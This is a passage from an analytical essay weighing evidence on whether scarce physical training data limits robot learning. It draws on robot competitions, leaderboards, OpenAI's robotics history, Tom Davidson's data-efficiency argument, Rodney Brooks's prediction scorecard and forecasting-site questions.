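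Holson chose tasks that he thought robots trained on teleoperated demonstrations would fail at. These robots typically had no sense of touch and little control of individual fingers, and he estimated their precision at 1 to 3 centimetres. He expected it to take three to ten years before a robot could do the hardest laundry task, hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out.

Three months later, robots had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes post-training a version of the company's π0.6 model on each task, with less than nine hours of data for most of them. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the tasks. A model without robot pretraining completed none of the tasks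 and averaged 9% progress, so knowledge from the web alone was far from enough.

Physical Intelligence failed at two gold tasks for reasons other than a lack of data. Its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules forbid. But Holson had also overestimated the importance of hardware. The newsletter post *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him admitting that he was wrong to think tasks such as spreading peanut butter needed force sensing or many-fingered hands.

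The Chinese company Star Motion Era later reported better results on three of the tasks. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) dates the results to 10 April, and Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the details.

| Task | Physical Intelligence | Star Motion Era |
|---|---|---|
| Peeling an orange | 2 min 46 s, with a tool | 1 min 47 s, without a tool |
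| Unlocking a lock with a key | 66 s | 49 s |
| Turning a sock inside out | 176 training samples | 120 training samples, about 30% faster |

This is progress, especially on the orange, though a better hand may have contributed as much as better training. But neither report gives a success rate. A company can film its best attempt, so a faster video doesn't show that the robot succeeds more than 52% of the time. What robots can do at least once has not stalled, but there are too few repeated tests to say whether they have become more reliable.

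Holson has since published a harder set of challenges. Companies will probably move on to those, and the original tasks may never get a proper second test.

### Other tests that stay the same

Several leaderboards now test many models on the same tasks. One of them, RoboChallenge, uses real robots. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* lists success rates of 9% for π0, 17.7% for its successor π0.5 and 37.3% for DM0, a model from February 2026. If each model had 300 trials, as the percentages suggest, luck is unlikely to explain the gaps.

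Epoch gives the same compute estimate for π0 and π0.5, so extra compute probably doesn't explain why the success rate doubled. More varied data or better methods could explain it.

NVIDIA maintains another leaderboard, RoboLab, and says its rankings closely match those from real robots. On one group of tasks, π0 succeeds in 6.4% of trials and π0-FAST, a later version, in 23.3%. NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, the newest of the three, succeeds in only 10%.

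These tests have weaknesses. Chen (2026) says in *RoboChallenge Annual Report* that real-world testing is still very limited. Chen is general manager of Dexmal, the company that developed DM0, and sits on RoboChallenge's committee. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that in RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of models, some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

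Companies also report progress in paid work. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer whose robots pack orders as saying that each generation from π0 to π0.6 brought a marked improvement. The quotation is on the company's own website, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the leaderboard results.

Running has improved even faster. At the World Humanoid Robot Games, an event unrelated to Holson's, the winning robot in the 2025 400-metre race took 1 minute 28 seconds, according to The Robot Report. A year later, a robot finished in 39.7 seconds, according to Roberts, a robotics professor in Australia. Santos and Hani's fourth sign of a shortage is that activities which need little of the scarce input do relatively well. Robots can practise running in simulation, so the data-wall view would predict their rapid progress. But a shortage of good hands would produce the same pattern,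 because running doesn't need them.

So there was no general stall in results by late 2026. That is only weak evidence against the data-wall view, because physical data grew along with compute and funding. A stall would be more informative if it happened while the amount of physical data stayed nearly flat.

### What else could cause a stall

Even if results did stop improving, the reason might be *reliability*, which gets harder as tasks get longer. A robot that completes each of ten steps with 95% probability completes the whole task with probability

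$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To complete the whole task 99% of the time, the robot would have to succeed at each step about 99.9% of the time, which means cutting its failure rate by a factor of fifty. Learning to recover from mistakes may be easier. If the robot notices every failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, it completes each step 99.75% of the time and the whole task 97.5% of the time. But recovery isn't always possible. Rivière and Denain rate cooking as especially hard partly because nobody can undo an overcooked meal.

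More demonstrations may make robots more reliable, but so can practice by trial and error, a better gripper or a simpler task. Dyna's first model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, but the similarity of the napkins made the task much easier.

*Hands and sensors* limited Physical Intelligence on the shirt and the orange, and the missing sense of touch may limit robots on other tasks.

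*Safety rules* can keep a capable robot out of use. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the warehouse robots in Rivière and Denain's report, works in an area without people. Holson points out that a humanoid falls over if it loses power, and that it has to move fast and with a lot of energy to keep its balance, so he prefers robots with wheels. More training data won't stop a heavy robot from being dangerous when it loses power.

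*Unit cost* is a simpler obstacle. Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 household robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner who charges $175 a visit. They put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000. At that price, even a robot that cleaned perfectly would take about 14 years to pay for itself.

Safety rules and cost mostly delay deployment rather than limit what robots can do in a test. Slow sales are therefore a poor sign of a data shortage, because robots could be improving steadily in the laboratory while almost nobody buys them.

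### Self-driving cars had plenty of data

Self-driving cars have taken a long time to deploy even though driving data is plentiful. Every car with cameras can record as it travels, and its driver supplies the demonstration for free. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported results from 500,000 hours of driving, about as many as Generalist AI claims for GEN-1. As compute increased, their models' prediction error fell steadily, as it does in language models, and the models drove better in simulation.

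Waymo's cars were on public roads in 2009, but Holson says he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. The company had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so the delay was 11 years if measured to that launch. The companies developing driverless taxis had an enormous amount of data, though the billions invested and the few taxis on the road might have suggested a shortage.

They had little data on rare events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry. That is a shortage of coverage, so the data-wall view could explain some of the delay. But a company also needs to show that its cars are safe, which takes a great deal of driving even if more data would no longer improve the model. If a system has had no failures in $n$ trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the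 road, so a company would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars are at least as safe by that measure.

Household robots may not need to wait as long as self-driving cars, because dropping a sock is much less serious than hitting a pedestrian. On the other hand, driving tolerates larger errors in position. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. If slow deployment is 90% likely when data is the binding constraint and 80% likely when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

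### OpenAI leaves robotics and comes back

OpenAI stopped working on robots and gave a lack of data as a reason. In 2018 and 2019, it had taught a robot hand to turn a block and then to solve a Rubik's cube. The model for the cube trained entirely in simulation, on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The hand solved the cube 60% of the time from an easier starting position and 20% from the hardest.

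In July 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that the company had disbanded its robotics team. He said that its methods made huge progress wherever there was enough data, and that a lack of data had held robotics back.

OpenAI's statement is better evidence than most statements about the shortage, because the company was giving up a project instead of raising money for one. It also suggests that 13,000 years of simulated experience were a poor substitute for varied real-world experience.

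But OpenAI was choosing between robotics and language models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 used about 360 times as much compute in 2020 as the Rubik's cube model had the year before. Language models could make use of that much compute because there was a huge stock of text to train them on. OpenAI's decision shows that an extra dollar achieved more in language than in robotics, but not whether a dollar spent on robotics would have achieved most if it went to data, robot hands or better methods.

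OpenAI later invested in the robotics companies 1X, Figure and Physical Intelligence, and began to rebuild its own robotics team in 2024. By then, vision-language models had given robots a way to use knowledge from the web. OpenAI's return to robotics fits the substitution view, because there was still very little robot data compared with text. It also fits the data-wall view, because companies had begun to collect robot data on a much larger scale.

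### The pattern that would point to data

A developer can narrow down the cause of a stall by letting a person teleoperate the same robot. Let $h$ be the success rate with a person in control, $f$ the policy's success rate in familiar settings and $a$ its success rate in unfamiliar ones. The failure rate in unfamiliar settings is then

$$1-a=(1-h)+(h-f)+(f-a)$$

Suppose a person controlling a robot succeeds at a task 95% of the time, while a learned policy controlling the same robot succeeds 85% of the time in familiar settings and 45% in unfamiliar ones. Of the policy's 55% failure rate in unfamiliar settings, 5 percentage points come from the hardware or the controls, 10 from the policy doing worse than the person in familiar settings, and 40 from poor transfer to unfamiliar ones. A better robot hand couldn't fix much of this. More varied data might, but so might a better way to learn from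 the existing data.

In the ablations of π0.5, a shortage of coverage hurt performance more with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones. When Physical Intelligence left out the training data from robot arms in people's homes, success fell from 83% to 57% with familiar objects and from 94% to 31% with unfamiliar ones.

| Cause of a stall | Where it would show most | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
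| Too little physical data | Unfamiliar places and objects, on tasks that a person can do with the same robot | New recordings, with the model and hardware unchanged |
| Hands and sensors | Tasks that a person also fails at with the same robot | A new hand or sensor |
| Reliability | Long tasks, even in familiar settings | Practice, or better recovery from mistakes |
| Safety rules and unit cost | Sales, while test results keep improving | Safer or cheaper robots |

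The first row still doesn't distinguish between the two views unless someone also tries the substitutes for new physical recordings. More compute, simulation and existing video would all have to fail to end the stall, and new recordings would then have to end it.

*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark from July, could supply the fixed tasks, since it includes 18 for real robots and 42 in simulation. Two results together would strongly support the data-wall view. First, leading models would use at least ten times as much compute at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026, with little new physical data, but their success rate on the real-robot tasks in unfamiliar settings would rise by less than 10 percentage points. Second, a developer would add varied physical recordings to the training of one of those models and change nothing else, and its success rate would rise by at least 15 points. The substitution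 view would have similarly strong support if success rates rose by at least 15 points over the same two years while the stock of physical recordings no more than doubled. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Each test would need at least several hundred trials to measure changes of this size.

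## How forecasters have used these signs

Some forecasters assume an answer to whether a shortage of physical data will limit progress, for example that AI will soon need much less data, and work out what would follow. The assumption is not evidence for either view, however careful the reasoning that follows from it. Others write down what they expect robots to be able to do, and change their minds if they turn out to be wrong. Forecasting websites ask questions about observable results, which later settle who was right.

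### A learning algorithm that needs little data

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in 2026 that a shortage of data won't stop AI from quickly automating most real-world work. He accepts much of the data-wall view about present systems, which would need millions of examples of every job. His argument is that those systems will be replaced:

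1. AI systems learn to do AI research as well as people. They then improve AI software very quickly inside data centres, with a roughly fixed number of chips. Davidson calls this a *software intelligence explosion*.
2. Their research produces a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does.
3. Although the AI systems develop the algorithm on digital tasks, it also works on tasks in the physical world.
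4. People record enough examples of each job within a few months.
5. Companies agree to share those recordings.

Davidson guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

For the second premise, Davidson points out that people prove data-efficient learning is possible. AI researchers could look for a better way to train models from scratch, generate synthetic data, or abandon the current approach. They could also improve *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from examples in its input without changing its parameters. GEN-1.5, which attempts a task after watching it once, already does something like this, but only after pretraining on a huge collection of recordings. Davidson admits that it's unclear how much more data-efficient language model training has become.

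The third premise depends on a distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, a learning algorithm from Google DeepMind, mastered both games by practising each. The Transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Davidson adds that AI companies can test for transfer directly by developing methods on coding and mathematics, checking whether they also help AI learn World of Warcraft or a government's IT systems, and keeping the methods that do.

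These examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not that it will need little data there. AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game and could generate as many practice games as it needed by playing against itself, while nobody has an exact simulator for a hand closing on a wet glass. Robot developers adopted the Transformer and then had to collect hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings to train it. In biology, large networks pretrained on data from millions of cells predicted the effect of altering two genes no better than adding together the effects of altering each gene separately. Human learning is Davidson's best example, because people learn both algebra and juggling from fairly little data.

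A commenter on the post suggests that the explosion might require the algorithm it is supposed to discover. Researchers need taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and must update it from a few examples as their field changes. AI may not be able to do this until it learns about as efficiently as people. Davidson gives a partial answer in his post, which is that AI could match human researchers while learning less efficiently, because it would work faster, know more and run as many copies. But he also thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, partly because little existing data demonstrates good taste.

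Davidson expects data shortages to slow the explosion once it begins, but not to stop it from accelerating. In his illustration, two steps that would have taken four months and one month take six months and one and a half. The shortage makes both steps 50% longer, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. If it made the second step six times as long, both would take six months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson sees no reason for the shortage to slow the second step proportionally more than the first, since neither could draw on human examples. He considers a shortage of compute a more serious threat to his argument, because some new methods help only in larger training runs.

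### Whether 300 years of recordings would be enough

Davidson suggests that 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for each job, giving AI 300 years' worth of experience in four months. His multiplication is right:

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 333\ \text{years}$$

These are working years of 2,000 hours each, so the recordings would last about 667,000 hours, or 76 years if played without a break. The recordings for this one job would exceed GEN-1's entire pretraining data.

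Micro1 already receives more than 160,000 hours of recordings a month, so it could record one job about every four months. Recording 1,000 jobs at once would take a million people. The recordings would cost about 133 billion yuan ($19 billion) at 200 yuan an hour, the middle of the Chinese price range for data recorded without a robot. That is expensive, but it is less than investors put into robotics in 2025, so the plan is not absurd.

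Whether 300 years of recordings is enough depends on how efficiently the algorithm learns. If a person needs three years to become good at a job, the recordings contain 100 times that much experience. Davidson notes that today's language models learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as many tokens as a person ever processes. If the same gap applied to jobs, better algorithms would still have to cut the need for data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The real gap may be much smaller, since a pretrained model doesn't start each job from nothing.

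A trainee also learns by trying something, feeling the result and correcting it, while a head camera only records what somebody else did, without the force of their grip. 1,000 people on similar assembly lines would also produce a lot of nearly identical video. The figure is most convincing for office work, where a screen recording captures most of what matters.

Companies may also refuse to share their data because an AI trained on it could help their competitors. Davidson gives the example of three companies that supply the sandwich industry and earn $1 each. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third could demand $4 of that because the others would need what it knows. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to sell first.

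His solution is for an AI company to train a separate model for each customer that nobody else can use. But then the 1,000 people would all have to work for the same customer. A business with 20 people doing a job would produce less than seven years of experience in four months, which would be enough only if AI learned about as efficiently as a person. Another comment under the post gives more weight than Davidson does to the difficulty of collecting data in each field and fitting AI into existing work.

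Some signs could support or weaken his argument before any explosion. The most direct is the fixed-data test, because a more data-efficient algorithm should get better results from the same measurements. In robotics, the hours needed for a new task should fall while the pretraining data stays the same. GEN-1 doesn't show this, because its pretraining data grew too. The best evidence would be a learning method that AI systems found on digital tasks and that then cut the data needed on a public robot dataset tenfold. The share of human video and its price are weak evidence either way, because the argument assumes that people will record plenty of it. A stall in robotics over the next two years would also be weak evidence against it, as long as people were still doing most AI research.

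### Better brains for the same bodies

Davidson's argument is about data and doesn't address hardware, which is a further difficulty for robotics. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that physical testing would slow robotics down even after AI had automated research. An AI system can test on a computer whether a new idea improves AI research, but testing an idea for robots requires robots, time and money.

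The article also compares human and robot hands. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while the Shadow dexterous hand, one of the most advanced with five fingers, can hold only 4 kilograms. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a robot hand from the Chinese company Unitree has 94 sensors. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding work on artificial muscles and more sensitive skins. A very capable AI might suggest a better layout for the sensors, but someone would still have to test whether the skin survives a month of hard use.

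One reader replied that people learn to control an unfamiliar robot remotely in hours, so an AI much more capable than people should be able to do the same. Such an AI could operate existing robots without first inventing better ones or collecting years of robot data.

This is a good objection for tasks that a person can do with the same robot. If the person also fails, Inference Magazine's argument about hardware applies. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, considers both explanations in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* and leans towards thinking that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies.

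Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, assume that robots become able to do most manual work, then estimate how quickly factories could build them. They think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production of humanoids could reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, up from about 16,000 in 2025. It would take time to build factories and to make enough precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb.

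If 1.5 million of those robots each recorded 2,000 hours of work in a year, they would produce 3 billion hours of data, or about 340,000 years, more than three times Goldberg's gap. That could end the data shortage, but nobody would order 1.5 million robots that couldn't already do useful work. The estimate assumes that the leap has happened, so it can't show whether a data shortage will prevent it, but it does show that robots could remain rare for years afterward for reasons unrelated to data.

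### Rodney Brooks keeps score

Brooks, who argued that robots can't learn dexterity from video without touch, expects much slower progress. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. His latest assessments of the robotics and AI predictions are in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and a mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

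| What Brooks predicted | When | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Very slow progress on hands with fingers |
| A robot can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Lab demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030 | No demonstration yet, so the product dates look too optimistic |
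| A robot can give elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct |
| A robot can carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | Correct |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Lab demonstration not before 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |

Brooks declared the elder-care and delivery predictions correct about 18 months early, because he had seen so little progress on either.

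Brooks's record supports his scepticism about robots arriving soon, but it is weaker evidence that he can predict when they will arrive. A "not before" prediction fails only if something happens early. His prediction about elder care robots would be correct whether they arrived in 2029 or 2079, and he now thinks they are much further away than 2028. A "by" prediction is riskier. For example, he has conceded that he was too optimistic in predicting more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026.

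Brooks also scores his own predictions. In January he wrote that a few laboratories had demonstrated single kinds of help for elderly people. In July he wrote that there was still no solid demonstration of even one. By "solid" he meant repeatable. Both statements can be true, but the score depends heavily on what counts as a demonstration. He has a stake in the subject, since his company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and he is a prominent critic of humanoids. But he explains each decision, so readers can disagree with it.

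In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, a 2025 post, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He blames this partly on data. He is confident that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data and training robots to learn the wrong thing, but less sure of his argument that learning itself may be the wrong approach. For elder care, he also wants better designs, materials and force control, which more recordings wouldn't provide. Because his predictions don't specify causes, poor data and poor hands will both be plausible explanations if the one about dexterity comes true.

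Brooks says suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, while hands with fingers have hardly improved. A suction gripper's rubber cup bends to fit the object and the vacuum holds it, so the robot mostly has to choose where to place the cup. He thinks a robot might learn this from images alone. Visual data, which is easy to collect, may therefore be enough where the gripper's design removes the need to control force.

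Brooks and Davidson also disagree about the speed of research. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks writes that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Davidson expects automated research to produce many years of progress in one year. Davidson could be right about office work and Brooks about robot hands if AI systems can shorten the time from idea to demonstration only for software.

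### Evidence that changed forecasts

Brooks's yearly reviews show how evidence has changed his expectations. In January 2025 he thought well-funded startups might demonstrate a robot that could get around a real home within the next few years. A year later he reported that nobody had shown one that could handle even a single step in a cluttered house. But he hadn't said beforehand how much a year without a demonstration should change his mind.

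Holson's Olympics is a better example, because he had published his expectations before the robots proved some of them wrong. He told Scientific American that robots could judge force by sight far better than he had expected. The camera shows the rubber on the robot's fingers bending as it grips, and the knife crushing the bread as the robot spreads peanut butter. His change of mind about force sensors is directly relevant to the substitution view, but the robots still learned from robot demonstrations. Their success shows that cameras can replace some sensors, but doesn't tell us whether human video can replace robot data.

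Public forecasts have also moved. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers robots for domestic tasks. In an October 2025 copy, 23 forecasters expected 3.47 million sales before 2031. Metaculus also gave a 45% chance at that time that, before 2030, a company would sell, for under $20,000, a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video. By July 2026 the chance had risen to 74%, according to *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*.

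The odds therefore rose from about 0.8 to 2.8, equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The question combines a price with an ability to learn from video, and the forecast doesn't show which became more likely. The rise may therefore not be strong support for the substitution view, which predicts something close to learning from video. Forecasters list falling Chinese prices and government subsidies as factors, as well as progress in learning, and many robots already cost less than $20,000.

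Forecasters sometimes disagree about which way the same evidence should move a forecast. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* lists Epoch's task report as a factor that increases uncertainty. This is reasonable, because the report found that robots are in real use in warehouses but work poorly in new places.

### The model car in Metaculus's question

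Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. The system must be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robot arms and written instructions. It must also pass a long Turing test, in which people question it and try to tell it apart from a human, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a copy of the question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

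In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for the first *weakly* general one. The second, easier question doesn't require a robot, so a reader might conclude that forecasters expect a shortage of physical data to delay general AI by about four years.

The two questions differ in other ways. The harder one has a two-hour Turing test in which people can send images and audio and are told to probe for weaknesses. The date when all the conditions are met is the date of the last one:

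$$T = \max(T_{\text{robot}},\ T_{\text{Turing}},\ T_{\text{other}})$$

If forecasters expected a robot to build the car in 2029 and an AI to pass the longer test in 2032, the gap would be about the same, but robots would not be the cause. The easier question also limits data, since it requires the system to learn an old video game from less than 100 hours of play.

The forecasts are very uncertain too. In June, the Metaculus range for the weakly general system ran from November 2026 to March 2032, which is wider than the gap between the two medians.

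Even the car condition alone wouldn't be a good test for a data shortage, because it doesn't limit how much robot data a developer may use. A company could record thousands of hours of people teleoperating robots to build model cars, then meet the condition with one successful demonstration. That demonstration would be impressive, since Rivière and Denain rate furniture assembly as early research, but it could happen whether or not a shortage of physical data is limiting robotics.

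Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* comes closer to testing transfer, because the robot has to cope with a wide range of chores and homes. In a December 2025 copy of the page, traders gave it a 49% chance before 2030. If such a robot were developed by then, Brooks would probably have been too pessimistic about homes, although a robot that stayed in the laboratory wouldn't contradict his predicted date for a product. It would still be unclear whether more data or better methods had made the difference.

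None of these questions has resolved, so they provide no record of how well forecasters read evidence about data.

### Thresholds that nobody has set

Brooks, Holson and the forecasting websites have all published tests in advance, but their tests specify what a robot must do, not how much data it may use to learn the task. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, which the newsletter Multiplier published in April 2026, addresses the dispute more directly. It names data as the likely constraint and says that this could change quickly as robots enter use and simulation improves. Yet it lists as open questions what role real-world training data plays and whether collecting it takes large numbers of robots, and it gives no level of data use, price or performance that would settle either question.

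Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions with Metaculus in the same month, which shows there is an audience for more precise ones. A useful question would specify both the task and the data. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that a robot will assemble an unfamiliar piece of furniture by the end of 2029, given at most ten hours of robot data for the task and a public list of all its pretraining data. They could also estimate the chance with no limit on robot data. If the two forecasts differed greatly, it would mean that the forecasters expect robot data to matter.
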